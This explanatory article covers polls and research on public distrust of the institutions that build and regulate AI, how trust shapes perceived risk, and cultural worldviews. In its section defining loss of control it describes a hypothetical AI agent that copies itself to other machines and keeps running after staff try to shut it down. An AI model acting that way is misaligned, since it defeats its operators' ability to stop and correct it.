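# Institutional distrust and public support for controlling advanced AI

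## What counts as distrust and as losing control of AI

Institutional distrust is the expectation that an organisation, such as a government, an army or a company, will fail or act against one's interests. It matters for advanced AI (systems that can carry out long, skilled tasks with little supervision) because these organisations build, buy and regulate it. Pollsters, psychologists and political scientists study how such distrust is related to fear of AI, support for laws that restrain it, and views on who should enforce those laws.

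In American polls from 2026, large majorities want AI to stay under human control, but far fewer people trust the institutions that would control it. AP-NORC, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 adults in late September 2026. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the US government to ensure that AI stays under human control, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). When asked which party would handle AI better, the largest group, 39%, trusted neither, according to Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026). Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* reports that 67% of adults have little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. *What the public thinks about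 AI and the implications for governance* (Dreksler, Clare and colleagues, 2025) described the same pattern in earlier American and British surveys, most of them from 2023.

The two answers are compatible, since a person can want a bridge inspected and still think poorly of the inspectors. About 80% of adults in AP-NORC's sample gave one answer and 39% gave the other, so the share who gave both could be anywhere from 19% to 39%. It is also unclear whether those people would back a real proposal anyway, oppose it, or hold out for a different regulator.

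### Trust and its parts

Institutional trust is the willingness to rely on an organisation because one expects it to be competent and well-intentioned. A well-intentioned organisation is honest about what it does and cares about the interests of people like oneself (goodwill). Researchers define trust in slightly different ways. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) gives confidence in a party's "reliability, integrity, or competence" as an example of how a survey might measure trust, which leaves out goodwill.

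People can doubt an institution's competence, goodwill or honesty without doubting all three. In 2023, 63% of Americans thought that government regulators understood emerging technologies too poorly to regulate them well, a figure that Dreksler, Clare and colleagues cite. That is a doubt about competence, and one can hold it even about honest officials. On goodwill, CBS News (2026) asked in May whether AI companies encourage the use of AI to give themselves more power, and 78% said yes. But 71% also said that the companies want to make scientific and medical advances, so at least 49% saw both motives. The closest recent question on honesty comes from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), for which interviewers telephoned 1,397 adults in March. It found that 76% thought businesses were not open enough about their use of AI. The distinction matters for policy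 because each doubt needs a different remedy. Better-paid technical staff may reassure someone who thinks a regulator is incompetent, but won't reassure someone who thinks the industry controls it.

Distrust is also stronger than a lack of trust. Interviewers for the March Quinnipiac poll asked respondents whether the people and organisations leading AI development represent their interests, and let them answer that they did not know enough to say. Only 5% said that AI's leaders represent them, while 47% said that they do not and 46% said they did not know enough. Nearly half the public therefore withheld trust without expressing distrust, so the 5% figure should not be reported as near-universal distrust. Many other polls do not separate the two as clearly. The headline figure from Pew's confidence question, for example, combines people who have "not too much" confidence with people who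 have none.

A third distinction is between trusting an institution in general and trusting it to handle AI. Someone may rely on the government for pensions and still doubt that it can oversee an AI laboratory. *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*, from the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, provides some evidence that people judge the tasks separately. The center surveyed 1,330 adult citizens in February and March 2026 and asked whether Kamala Harris, who lost the 2024 presidential election, would have done better than Donald Trump in eight policy areas. The share of Democrats who said "better" exceeded the share of Republicans by 75 or 76 points on immigration, inflation and the economy, but by 65 points on AI regulation, the smallest gap of the eight. Partisanship still accounts for most of the answer, and the question is about two politicians rather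 than institutions, but opinions on AI do not simply match opinions on other issues.

### Loss of control and misuse

Loss of control means that an AI system acts in ways its operators did not intend and cannot stop or correct. Suppose a company uses an AI agent to run its servers, and the agent copies itself to machines elsewhere and keeps working after the staff try to shut it down. This is loss of control because the staff did not intend the copying and cannot stop the agent. If they had noticed the copying and switched the agent off, it would have been only a malfunction.

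Misuse is harm that people do on purpose with an AI system that works as they intend. A criminal misuses an AI system by having it write software to disable a hospital's computers, and a government does so by using a reliable system to track its peaceful opponents. Nobody has lost control of the system in either case, and tighter control by its operator would make matters worse. The public distinguishes misuse from loss of control. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a second poll from September by Quinnipiac University Poll, found that 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% were more concerned about autonomous agents doing so.

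The phrase "under human control" is looser than either definition. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 81% wanted a human and an AI tool to read medical scans together even if the tool alone had proved more accurate than a human, and 80% were unwilling to work under an AI supervisor. These people also want human control, but they may not be thinking of a runaway system. AP-NORC's eight in ten probably include many of them, so the figure is a poor measure of how many Americans fear loss of control in the strict sense.

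Perceived risk is how likely and how serious a person judges a harm to be, as measured by survey answers. Most polls ask only how "concerned" people are, which doesn't separate likelihood from seriousness. Safety regulation means binding rules to prevent severe harm from advanced AI, such as required testing, licences, limits on development or bans. Pollsters usually ask about "regulation" without specifying its purpose, so a respondent may have jobs or privacy in mind.

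### How concerned Americans are

In AP-NORC's September poll, 64% of adults said AI is developing too fast in the United States, 27% said the pace is about right and 8% said it is too slow. Majorities of both Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) said "too fast", and similar shares of each party wanted the government to prioritise human control. Confidence in the politicians who would act on these concerns is low. Labow reports that 31% approve of President Trump's handling of AI, while 23% trust the Democratic Party more on the issue and 21% trust the Republican Party more.

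Annenberg's February and March survey measures demand for rules more directly. In it, 65% said that the government had done too little to regulate AI, 26% about the right amount and 8% too much. Majorities of both Democrats (77%) and Republicans (53%) said "too little". Asked who should take the lead, 52% chose the federal government and 15% the states, while a third were not sure, according to Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The centre repeated part of the survey in June and July, when 68% said "too little". That rise could be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of 2.1 points to a rise of 7.2. By contrast, opposition to new data centres nearby rose from 49% to 61% over the same period, well beyond what chance would explain.

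*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026), written for the website Our World in Data, compares five national surveys to see whether such results depend on one pollster's choices. Roser used only probability samples, in which the pollster picks people at random, and left out the many polls of volunteers who sign up online, because those can be badly misleading. All five surveys, from Pew, Gallup, Quinnipiac, Annenberg and Ipsos, had more negative than positive answers. The size of the gap varied a good deal with the answers offered, as three of the surveys illustrate. The wording of the first comes from Pew Research Center (2026).

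| Survey | What respondents chose between | Negative | Middle | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, June 2026 | More concerned, more excited, or equally both, about AI in daily life | 52% | 37% | 9% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July 2026 | Five steps from very positive to very negative impact on the US over ten years | 39% | 35% | 18% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, March 2026 | More good than harm, or more harm than good, in day-to-day life | 55% | Not offered | 34% |

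The last column alone could suggest either that enthusiasm for AI is rare or that it is fairly common. When a middle answer is offered, more than a third of people choose it, and many of them would presumably have given a more positive answer if pressed. None of this carries over to the rest of the world. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that Gallup polled 37 countries and found that in 34 of them more adults had positive than negative feelings about AI.

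### Reading the statistics

A poll percentage measures how many people gave an answer at one time, but not why they gave it. Comparing groups within a poll is only of limited help in explaining their answers. In Annenberg's first survey, 83% of those who expected AI's impact to be very negative said that the government had done too little, against 43% of those who expected it to be very positive. Pessimism may lead people to want regulation, or people may be pessimistic because they see that nobody is regulating AI. A third factor could also influence both answers. Party is an obvious candidate, since Democrats in that survey were more pessimistic than Republicans and more supportive of regulation.

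A correlation, written *r*, summarizes such a pattern as a number between −1 and 1. To calculate it, researchers restate each answer as how far it is above or below the average answer, in units of the standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average). They then multiply each person's two results together and average the products. The correlation is positive if people high on one measure tend to be high on the other, negative if they tend to be low on it, and near zero if there is no straight-line relation. Annenberg interviewed 1,241 people in both of its surveys, and the correlation between their first and second answers on AI's impact on the country was 0.64. Opinions were fairly stable, but many people had shifted within four months.

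That instability matters for research on distrust because random noise in answers weakens every correlation that involves them. If the true correlation between distrust and fear of AI were 0.5, and each measure had a reliability of 0.64, a survey would show a correlation of only about 0.32. (Some people in Annenberg's panel surely did change their minds, so 0.64 may understate the question's reliability.) A weak correlation in a single survey is therefore not strong evidence that two attitudes are only weakly related.

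A standardised coefficient goes a step further by taking several predictors into account at once. It is the change in an outcome, in standard deviations, that goes with a one-standard-deviation change in one predictor when the others are held fixed. Suppose a researcher predicts concern about AI from distrust of government, age and party:

concern = *b*₁ × distrust + *b*₂ × age + *b*₃ × party + error

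If *b*₁ is 0.3, of two people of the same age and party, the one whose distrust is a standard deviation higher will on average be 0.3 standard deviations more concerned. On a ten-point scale with a standard deviation of 2.5, that is three-quarters of a point. The researcher has ruled out age and party as the whole explanation, but not anything missing from the equation, such as a habit of expecting the worst. Adding predictors doesn't always help. If distrust raises concern by making people expect weak enforcement, holding those expectations fixed will hide the effect the researcher is looking for.

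Experiments deal with this problem by assigning the difference between groups at random. In a conjoint experiment, people choose between proposals whose features vary at random. A respondent might choose between two plans for an AI regulator, one run by a federal agency with the power to ban systems and the other run by independent scientists with the power to fine companies. The next respondent sees other combinations. If people choose plans with scientists in charge 56% of the time and plans with a federal agency in charge 48% of the time, putting scientists in charge instead of a federal agency has an effect of 8 percentage points, averaged over all the other features. Because the features were assigned at random, the only other possible explanation for the difference is luck in the draw.

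The average response to scientists may conceal one group that likes them and another that dislikes them, and choosing between hypothetical plans is different from voting. The experimenter also randomises the plans but not how much respondents trust institutions. If distrustful respondents react more warmly to the scientists than trusting respondents do, the experiment shows that the two groups differ, but not that distrust is the reason.

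### Why the wording of a question matters

Two polls taken within weeks of each other suggest how much wording can affect answers about AI regulation. Annenberg let people answer that the government had done too little, too much or "about the right amount" to regulate AI, and 65% said too little. Quinnipiac asked whether the government is "doing enough to regulate the use of AI, or not", and 74% said it is not. Only 13% told Quinnipiac that the government is doing enough, half the 26% who chose Annenberg's middle answer. Without that option, some mildly satisfied people probably said the government was not doing enough. The nine-point difference can't all be attributed to wording, because Quinnipiac interviewed people by phone and most of Annenberg's respondents answered online. To isolate the effect of wording, a pollster would have to give each version to a random half of the same sample.

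Some findings hardly change with the answer options offered. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* reports that 63% chose "too quickly" in February on a question with a "not sure" option, close to AP-NORC's 64%. The 16% who were not sure seem to have come mainly from answers other than "too quickly".

Answers to questions about trust depend more on how the question is asked. *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* (Balara, 2026) reports an April 2026 Fox News poll that asked registered voters which party would better handle AI. The Democrats were named by 51% and the Republicans by 46%, leaving 3% for every other response. Five months later, 39% of adults in an AP-NORC poll said that neither party can be trusted with AI. The samples differ, and opinion may have soured over the summer, but neither is likely to account for a gap of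 that size. People can prefer one party while distrusting both, and a poll that asks only which party they prefer will not detect that distrust.

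## How trust in an institution shapes the judgement of a risk

Few people can inspect an AI system themselves, but most have an opinion of the companies that build AI and the officials who oversee it. Psychologists who study risk have long argued that people who know little about a hazard judge it by their opinion of those who manage it.

Suppose an electricity company puts an AI agent in charge of part of the grid. To judge the danger, a customer would need to know how often the agent makes mistakes and whether engineers could switch it off in time. She knows neither, so she answers an easier question, whether the people in charge care about customers like her and know what they are doing. If she thinks they do, she concludes that the agent is probably safe. If she expects them to cut corners, she concludes that it is dangerous. In both cases she judges the risk by how much she trusts the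 managers, although she has learned nothing about the agent.

Relying on trust to judge a risk is often sensible, because careful managers make a hazard less dangerous and honest ones give reliable information about it. But while people who trust a regulator to control AI will worry less, those who believe its warnings about AI will worry more.

### Knowledge and the trust shortcut

In *Perception of Hazards*, Siegrist and Cvetkovich (2000) studied which hazards people judge by their trust in the authorities in charge. Their 91 participants rated 25 technologies and activities for risk, benefit, their own knowledge of the hazard, and their trust in the authorities managing it. The last rating measured social trust, which in risk research means relying on those who manage a hazard because they seem to share one's values. Social trust correlated strongly with both perceived risk and perceived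 benefit for hazards that participants knew little about, but had no significant correlation with either for familiar hazards.

A much larger replication did not confirm that people use the shortcut only when they lack knowledge. If they did, advanced AI should be close to an ideal case. Pauer, Rutjens and colleagues (2024), in *Is the Effect of Trust on Risk Perceptions a Matter of Knowledge*, put the same questions to 1,070 Dutch and German students and American online workers. They asked about the original 25 hazards and eight more, though not about AI. Greater trust still predicted lower perceived risk, with a standardised coefficient of −0.16. The analysis compares each person's answers with that person's own average, so anxious people who give gloomy answers about everything cannot explain the link.

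Knowledge, however, had the opposite effect to the one Siegrist and Cvetkovich found. The coefficient was −0.15 where people felt they knew little and −0.18 where they felt they knew a lot. The gap of 0.03 hardly matters in practice, but its direction is the opposite of what the original theory predicts, and the sample was almost twelve times as large as theirs. People seem to use the shortcut whether or not they feel informed.

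Pauer and colleagues also found some evidence that trust matters more when people feel they have little control over a hazard. Among hazards that people met often, the coefficient was −0.27 where they felt they had little control and −0.20 where they felt they had more. Control made no difference among hazards they rarely met. The researchers had not specified this analysis precisely in advance, so the finding is tentative. If it holds for AI, trust should matter more as people come across AI at work and find that they have no say in how their employer uses it.

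Some researchers think the effect is minor. In the replication, people's average trust across all 33 hazards correlated at −0.22 with their average perceived risk, so trust accounts for about 5% of the differences between people in perceived risk. The psychologist Lennart Sjöberg argued that it matters more whether people think the science behind a technology is mature, which he called epistemic trust. *The Effects of Epistemic Trust and Social Trust on Public Acceptance*, a study of genetically modified food in China, recounts his argument and a Swedish case behind it, a referendum on storing nuclear waste near the town of Storuman. People there could trust the experts and still reject the site, because they doubted that anyone yet understood all the dangers.

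Sjöberg's objection applies especially strongly to AI. A person may believe that an AI company's staff are honest and competent and still think that nobody knows how to control a system much more capable than its makers. Her fear of losing control does not come from distrust of the company, so better managers would not remove it.

### Shared values and past performance

People can rely on an institution out of trust or out of confidence, which Earle (2010) distinguishes in *Trust in Risk Management*. He defines trust as reliance based on one's relationship with the other party, which in risk research usually means a sense of shared values. Confidence is reliance based on the other party's past behaviour or on constraints on its future behaviour. A patient who relies on a doctor because they belong to the same church has trust, while one who relies on a surgeon because nearly all the surgeon's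 patients recovered has confidence. Twyman, Harvey and Harries (2008), in *Trust in motives, trust in competence*, found that an adviser's record and the similarity of the adviser's values separately influence how people respond to advice about risk.

The distinction may help explain why researchers disagree about how strong the shortcut is. Earle and Siegrist (2008), in *Trust, Confidence and Cooperation model*, reviewed studies, some of which reported strong links between trust and perceived risk and others almost none. They concluded that the link depends mainly on how much moral importance people attach to an issue and how much they know about it. The replication by Pauer and colleagues has since weakened the evidence that knowledge affects the link, but it did not test moral importance.

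The way trust was measured adds to the confusion. Siegrist and Cvetkovich said they measured social trust, but their question asked how much "confidence" people had in the authorities regulating each item, which is closer to a judgement of competence. Pauer and colleagues added a question about whether the authorities were motivated to prevent harm. Knowledge slightly strengthened the link between trust and perceived risk with that measure too.

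People have little past performance by which to judge a company developing advanced AI, because nobody has managed a system far more capable than people for twenty years without an accident. They are left to judge whether the company shares their values and what constrains it. A company will struggle to convince both conservatives and progressives that it shares their values, but a law can constrain it whatever either group thinks of the company. By Earle's definition, inspections or legal liability could create confidence among people who will never trust the company itself.

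### Why trust is easier to lose than to gain

In *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy* (1993), Slovic argued that trust is much easier to destroy than to create, which he called the asymmetry principle. He had tested it in a survey whose data he later released as *Role of Trust in Risk Perception and Risk Management, April 1992* (1998). Respondents imagined a nuclear power plant in their own community and rated how much each of 45 possible news events would raise or lower their trust in the plant's management. Bad news lowered trust far more than good news raised it.

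Part of the reason is that bad events are easier to notice. An accident happens on a particular day and makes the news, while a year of safe operation gives the news nothing to report. Distrust also tends to sustain itself. People who distrust an operator avoid dealing with it and discount its reassurances, so they seldom see evidence that might change their minds. Slovic saw the resulting conflicts as a side effect of participatory democracy, made worse by social and technological changes that systematically destroy trust, rather than as a result of public ignorance or irrationality.

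Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the asymmetry principle, and the role of prior beliefs*, offered a different explanation. They surveyed 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food and also found that bad news had more effect than good news. But most of the British public opposed such food, and opponents may have given more weight to news that confirmed their opinion. The answers largely fitted this explanation, since people with clear views for or against the food interpreted events to match those views. Bad news still had more effect than good news only among people with intermediate views.

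Americans are also more negative than positive about AI, so a survey like Slovic's about an AI company would probably find a large asymmetry, but some of it would only reflect existing dislike. A true asymmetry would probably appear mainly among the undecided. Nearly half of Quinnipiac's March sample were undecided about whether AI's leaders represent them.

Poortinga and Pidgeon also found that people saw four measures as especially important for keeping their trust in the regulation of modified food: labels, public consultation, a test to detect modified produce, and liability of biotechnology companies for any damage. All but the consultation would let people check on the companies or make the companies pay for harm, so these three fit Earle's idea of confidence better than his idea of trust.

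### Whether attitudes to the technology come first

If people read news about an institution in light of what they already think of a technology, their view of the technology may shape their trust in the institution, rather than the reverse. An electricity customer may find the idea of a machine running the grid unsettling before she has thought about the company. Her unease then leads her to call the AI agent risky and the company reckless. A pollster would record high distrust and high perceived risk, just as if distrust of the company had led her to call the agent risky.

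*Trust in Risk Regulation* (Poortinga and Pidgeon, 2005) used three sets of British survey data to compare two models of how trust relates to the acceptability of genetically modified food. In the causal chain model, trust in regulators helps to determine whether people find the food acceptable, while in the associationist model, people start from a general evaluation of the food and express it in their answers about trust, risk and benefit. The data favoured the associationist model. A general feeling that modified food is good or bad, which psychologists call affect, accounted for much of what the answers about risk, benefit, trust and acceptability had in common.

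A simple calculation shows how well this account can imitate the shortcut. Suppose that trust has no effect on anything. Suppose also that a person's general liking for a technology has a correlation of 0.7 with trust, 0.7 with perceived benefit and −0.7 with perceived risk. If nothing else connects these answers, the correlation between any two of them is the product of their correlations with liking. For trust and perceived risk that gives

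0.7 × −0.7 = −0.49

which most survey researchers would call a strong link. The same example reproduces another result that seems to support the shortcut. Siegrist and Cvetkovich found that people who saw more risk in a hazard tended to see less benefit, and that this correlation shrank once they controlled for trust. In the example, the correlation between risk and benefit is also −0.49, and controlling for trust changes it to

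(−0.49 − (−0.49 × 0.49)) / (1 − 0.49²) = −0.33

It shrinks although trust causes nothing, because a person's trust is a clue to how much they like the technology.

If trust in regulators reduces perceived risk by making people like a technology, controlling for liking instead would hide that effect too. Surveys such as Poortinga and Pidgeon's can therefore make the associationist view plausible, but they cannot rule out that the process starts with trust. They also do not show where the general evaluation comes from. One possible source is a person's cultural worldview, a general preference about how society should be ordered.

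Some evidence on AI supports the associationist view. Brookings' *Why people mistrust AI advancements* names emotions about AI, such as fear and excitement, among the key factors in whether people trust it, along with how useful they think it is and how well they understand it. The evidence on medical AI is less consistent with this view. *Ethical concerns toward medical artificial intelligence and acceptance intentions* reports that people who saw more risk had less trust, as both accounts predict, but that perceived risk was also positively associated with their attitude to the technology. If one general feeling drove all the answers, people who saw more risk should have had a worse attitude. The researchers had not expected this result, and they drew no causal conclusions because the survey was taken at a single time.

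### Evidence that could separate the two accounts

In *Trust and Risk Perception*, a review of the field, Siegrist (2021) concludes that the importance of trust varies with the hazard and the group of people. He also notes that most studies are surveys, which provide little evidence about causes, and calls for experiments on whether trust shapes attitudes to a technology or follows from them.

One such experiment would change people's opinion of the managers without changing what they know about the technology. If perceived risk then changed, trust would have to be at least part of the cause. Another would give people news about the technology alone and measure whether their trust in the managers changed. Both experiments could find an effect, since trust and perceived risk could influence each other.

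*Agency Communication, Community Outrage, and Perception of Risk* (Sandman, Miller and colleagues, 1993) reports something close to the first experiment. Participants read invented news stories about an environmental hazard, which varied in whether the agency in charge responded to citizens' concerns. In two of the three experiments, readers whose story described a public meeting full of distrust and controversy rated the risk higher than readers whose story showed no sign of either, although the stories gave the same information about the hazard. This is better evidence for the shortcut than any of the correlations, but readers may have taken the neighbours' anger, rather than the agency's conduct, as a sign that something was wrong.

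Elections offer a similar test outside the laboratory because they replace the officials in charge without changing the technology. If supporters of the losing party became more afraid of AI soon after an election, a long-standing dislike of AI could not easily explain the change.

### Trust and the perceived risk of AI

Most research on attitudes to AI cannot separate the two accounts either. Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025), in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, reviewed 251 studies published between 2011 and 2025. Nearly 60% used surveys, and only 12.4% used survey experiments. The word "trust" appeared more than a hundred times in the average paper, although only about a tenth of the papers were specifically about trust.

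Biały and colleagues conclude that trust in an institution can act as a proxy for confidence in its AI. A patient may accept a diagnostic system because she trusts the health service that uses it, without knowing how accurate the system is. They also found that perceptions of AI depend on whether an institution uses it for care, as in hospitals and schools, or for control, as in policing and defence. That difference could come from trust in hospitals, but it could equally arise because people would rather receive a diagnosis than be watched. The studies also provide little evidence about the most advanced systems, since hardly any dealt with artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.

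*Trust, experience, and innovation* (Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen, 2025) tested a broader form of trust, general trust in science, in a large survey of American adults. Concern about what AI might do varied with this trust, and also with gender, with whether people had used a chatbot such as ChatGPT, and with whether they preferred precaution or unrestricted innovation. The link with trust in science is consistent with people using the shortcut, but the link with precaution suggests that general attitudes to new technology matter too. Trust in science is also a poor measure of trust in those who manage AI. Some scientists build AI and others warn the public about it, so people who trust science may hear both reassurance and alarm.

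Asking about AI scientists avoids some of this ambiguity. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025) used a national panel of American adults to compare views of AI scientists, climate scientists and scientists in general on credibility, prudence, lack of bias, willingness to correct mistakes, and benefit to society. AI scientists were rated worst overall, mainly because of one question about prudence, on whether their science is causing unintended consequences. Unfamiliarity does not seem to be the reason, since views of AI scientists did not improve significantly between 2024 and 2025, even as AI became more common in everyday life, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's summary of the research, *AI Perceived More Negatively than Climate Science or Science in General*.

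The survey is weaker evidence than it first appears that the public fears AI because it distrusts AI's makers. The question that produced most of the difference is hardly about the scientists' character. Someone who thinks AI is having unintended consequences is judging AI, but the survey counts this as a judgement of the people who make it. A correlation between this measure and fear of AI would partly be a correlation of fear with itself. It would be more informative to know whether people think AI scientists are honest, and whether those who doubt it are more afraid.

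Comparing political parties also suggests that trust in scientists is not the main source of worry about AI. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *AI Topline 1* (2026), a survey of 2,519 American adults in October 2025, found that 48.6% thought AI very or extremely risky for society. Democrats and Republicans differed in how much they trusted scientists to keep the public's interests in mind, yet attitudes to AI were not polarised. Annenberg's summary adds that Republicans' confidence in scientists fell after the Covid-19 pandemic. If low trust in scientists were a major cause of fear of AI, Republicans should now be the more worried party, but in AP-NORC's September 2026 poll they were less likely than Democrats to say that AI is developing too fast. Other differences between the parties could be hiding an effect of trust, but that effect is probably not large.

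### How learning about AI affects trust in government

An experiment on government use of AI found the reverse effect, in which what people learn about a technology affects their trust in the institution that uses it. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, studied delegation, in which a government hands a task to an agent it cannot fully monitor. They argued that AI worsens three familiar problems of delegation. Officials may be unable to understand the AI's decisions, citizens may be unable to challenge them, and the state may lose the staff needed to take the work back.

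The analysis covered 1,198 people in the United Kingdom. Each person read three short descriptions of government work, one on tax, one on welfare benefits and one on assessing the risk of releasing defendants on bail. The version of each description was chosen at random. In one version, human officials did the work. In another, an AI system handled routine tasks and brought clear benefits. The other three described the same benefits, and each added a paragraph about one of the three problems. After each description, people answered questions about trust in government, about control, and about how much AI the state should use.

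Reading only about the benefits raised trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71, but it also raised people's sense of losing control by 0.36 points on a seven-point scale. Reading about problems had much larger effects. In all three versions that described problems, trust fell below its level in the version with human officials, and the sense of losing control rose from 4.14 to about 5.4. Between 66% and 71% of these readers wanted the state to use less AI. The results were similar for tax, welfare and bail.

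Participants were assigned descriptions at random, so the descriptions must have caused these differences. Even a paragraph about software for tax returns could change whether people think the government acts in its citizens' best interests. But readers who learned that the state had adopted a system whose decisions nobody can challenge also learned something about the state's judgement, not just about the technology. Wuttke and colleagues did not test a version in which human officials made decisions that nobody could challenge, which might have lowered trust just as much. They also measured reactions within minutes of people reading about a hypothetical scheme, and these may be a poor guide to opinions a month later.

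The sense of losing control in this experiment also differs from loss of control over AI. People rated whether "we are losing control over the important decisions of government" and whether anonymous forces make the decisions that affect their lives. Someone could agree with both even if the AI system did exactly what its operators intended. The experiment therefore shows that AI in government can make people feel politically powerless, but not that it makes them fear a system that nobody can stop.

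If distrust makes a hazard seem worse and news of AI's problems also lowers trust, distrust and fear of AI can reinforce each other. A government that introduces an opaque system may lose some trust, and its citizens may then see more danger in the next one. A survey taken during this process would show a correlation that combines both effects, so attributing it to distrust alone would exaggerate how much distrust increases fear of AI.

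## Cultural worldviews and attitudes to AI

A general feeling about AI may shape both how dangerous people think it is and how far they trust its makers. The work of the anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky could explain where that feeling comes from. In *Risk and Culture* (1982), they argued that people fear the dangers that discredit a social order they dislike, and play down the dangers that discredit the order they prefer. For example, someone who blames big business for inequality will readily believe that a factory is poisoning a river, because it gives her another reason to restrain business, while someone who admires business will ask for more evidence.

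### Four ways of life and two scales

Cultural theory classifies social relations by two properties. "Group" is how far people see themselves as part of a collective, and "grid" is how far rank and rules limit their freedom. *Navigating the Cultural Maze* (Borozdina, Tumlison and colleagues, 2024) describes the four ways of life that result from combining them. Hierarchists have strong groups and strong rules, and value order. Egalitarians want a strong group without ranks. Individualists want neither a strong group nor ranks, and value free choice. Fatalists live under tight constraints without belonging to a group, and attribute most of what happens to them to chance. A common questionnaire has three statements for each way of life, such as the hierarchist statement that society's troubles are caused by people who do not obey those in authority.

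Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, and his colleagues replaced the four types with two scales, one from hierarchy to egalitarianism and the other from individualism to communitarianism. Respondents score as more hierarchical if they agree that the country has gone too far in pushing equal rights, and as more individualist if they agree that the government interferes too much in everyday life. Everyone gets a score on both scales, so researchers can compare groups such as hierarchical individualists and egalitarian communitarians. Critics object that these scales leave out fatalism and treat hierarchy as merely the opposite of egalitarianism.

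Kahan also offered a psychological explanation. People tend to fit their beliefs about disputed facts to the values that define their cultural identities, a tendency that his research group, the Cultural Cognition Project, calls cultural cognition. People find it easier to believe that behaviour they admire is good for society than that it is dangerous. They may sincerely think that they are following the evidence.

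### What the theory implies for AI

The theory implies that people with different worldviews will fear different things about AI. Egalitarians should worry most about AI that enriches a few companies, replaces workers or discriminates against minorities. Individualists should worry about governments using AI to watch and control citizens. They should also doubt that commercial AI is dangerous, since accepting that it is would justify restrictions on business. Hierarchists should fear AI that undermines established authority, for instance by mass-producing forged videos of officials, but they should be fairly relaxed about its use by the police or the army.

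The theory's predictions are less clear for loss of control, because they depend on whom people hold responsible. If a company racing its competitors builds a system that nobody can stop, the failure discredits markets, so egalitarians should find the danger believable and individualists should not. Hierarchists should doubt the danger if an army builds the same system, because the failure would then discredit military authority. But hierarchists also value order, so they should hate a machine that obeys nobody. This flexibility makes the theory interesting for AI but hard to refute, because after almost any survey a researcher can think of some social order that the feared danger discredits.

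Whether people believe a warning should also depend on the proposed remedy. In one of the Cultural Cognition Project's studies, individualists and hierarchists became less willing to believe information about global warming when they read that the solution was stricter pollution control, and more willing when they read that it was nuclear power. *Geoengineering and the Science Communication Environment* later applied the same idea to technologies for cooling the planet. If AI is similar, a person who dislikes government regulation may doubt a warning about runaway AI because it comes with a call for licences. In that case, people who oppose the regulator would see less risk, whereas the trust shortcut implies that people who distrust a regulator should worry more.

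### How balanced information divided people on nanotechnology

The experiment most relevant to new technologies concerned nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of atoms and molecules. *The Future of Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions* (Kahan, Braman and colleagues, 2008) surveyed 1,862 American adults in December 2006. More than 80% had heard little or nothing about the technology. About 1,500 participants read only a short neutral definition. The other 350 or so also read a paragraph on possible benefits, such as stain-resistant clothing and new medical treatments, and one on possible risks, such as harm from breathing in tiny particles. Everyone then rated the balance of risks and benefits from 1 (risks greatly outweigh benefits) to 4 (benefits greatly outweigh risks).

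| Worldview | Read only the definition | Also read about benefits and risks | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical individualists | 2.65 | 2.81 | +0.16 |
| Egalitarian individualists | 2.56 | 2.60 | +0.04 |
| Hierarchical communitarians | 2.63 | 2.47 | −0.16 |
| Egalitarian communitarians | 2.73 | 2.57 | −0.16 |
| All participants | 2.66 | 2.65 | −0.01 |

The information moved some groups towards seeing benefits and others towards seeing risks, so there was no apparent effect on average. Hierarchical individualists started slightly below egalitarian communitarians, a difference that could be due to chance, and ended 0.24 points above them.

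Individualism seems to have divided participants more than hierarchy did. Hierarchical communitarians shifted just as far towards seeing risk as egalitarian communitarians, although the theory predicts that hierarchists will dismiss technological risks. The evidence is also thin. Differences of 0.16 are small on a scale that spans three points, and with 350 informed participants split into four groups, a typical group had fewer than a hundred people. Kahan and colleagues also used one-sided tests, which make it easier for a result in the predicted direction to count as significant. Even so, the split between hierarchists and egalitarians was significant only at the 10% level.

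The experiment also suggests caution in interpreting another common finding, that people who know a technology well tend to like it. Among participants who read only the definition, 81% of those familiar with nanotechnology thought its benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 47% of the others. But the familiar group also worried less about guns, mad cow disease and nuclear power, which knowing about nanotechnology can hardly explain. Individualists were more likely both to have read about nanotechnology and to dismiss risks in general. People who follow AI closely may be similarly unrepresentative, so teaching other people about AI would not necessarily lead them to the same views.

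The pattern can reverse depending on which use of a technology people have in mind. *Toward a Comprehensive Strategy for Nanotechnology Risk Communication* (Kahan and Rejeski, 2009) describes an experiment in which all participants read the same balanced information, but with different applications emphasised. When the emphasis was on consumer goods, individualists saw greater benefits, while egalitarians and communitarians saw greater risks. When it was on monitoring pollution, which helps governments to regulate industry, these views reversed. A question about "AI" doesn't specify an application, so an individualist who thinks of a shopping assistant may answer differently from one with identical values who thinks of a tax inspector.

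In the same experiment, emphasising that nanotechnology could reduce frightening dangers, such as arsenic in groundwater or attacks with biological weapons, made people think that nanotechnology was riskier. Cultural cognition theory did not predict this result. The researchers suspected that anxiety about the original danger had spread to the technology.

### Whose expertise people accept

Worldviews also affect which experts people believe. Kahan and Rejeski summarise an experiment in which researchers presented arguments about nanotechnology as the views of invented policy experts. Participants tended to side with the expert whose values seemed closest to their own, whichever position that expert took. When participants saw experts with values like theirs on both sides of the debate, the cultural groups' views moved closer together.

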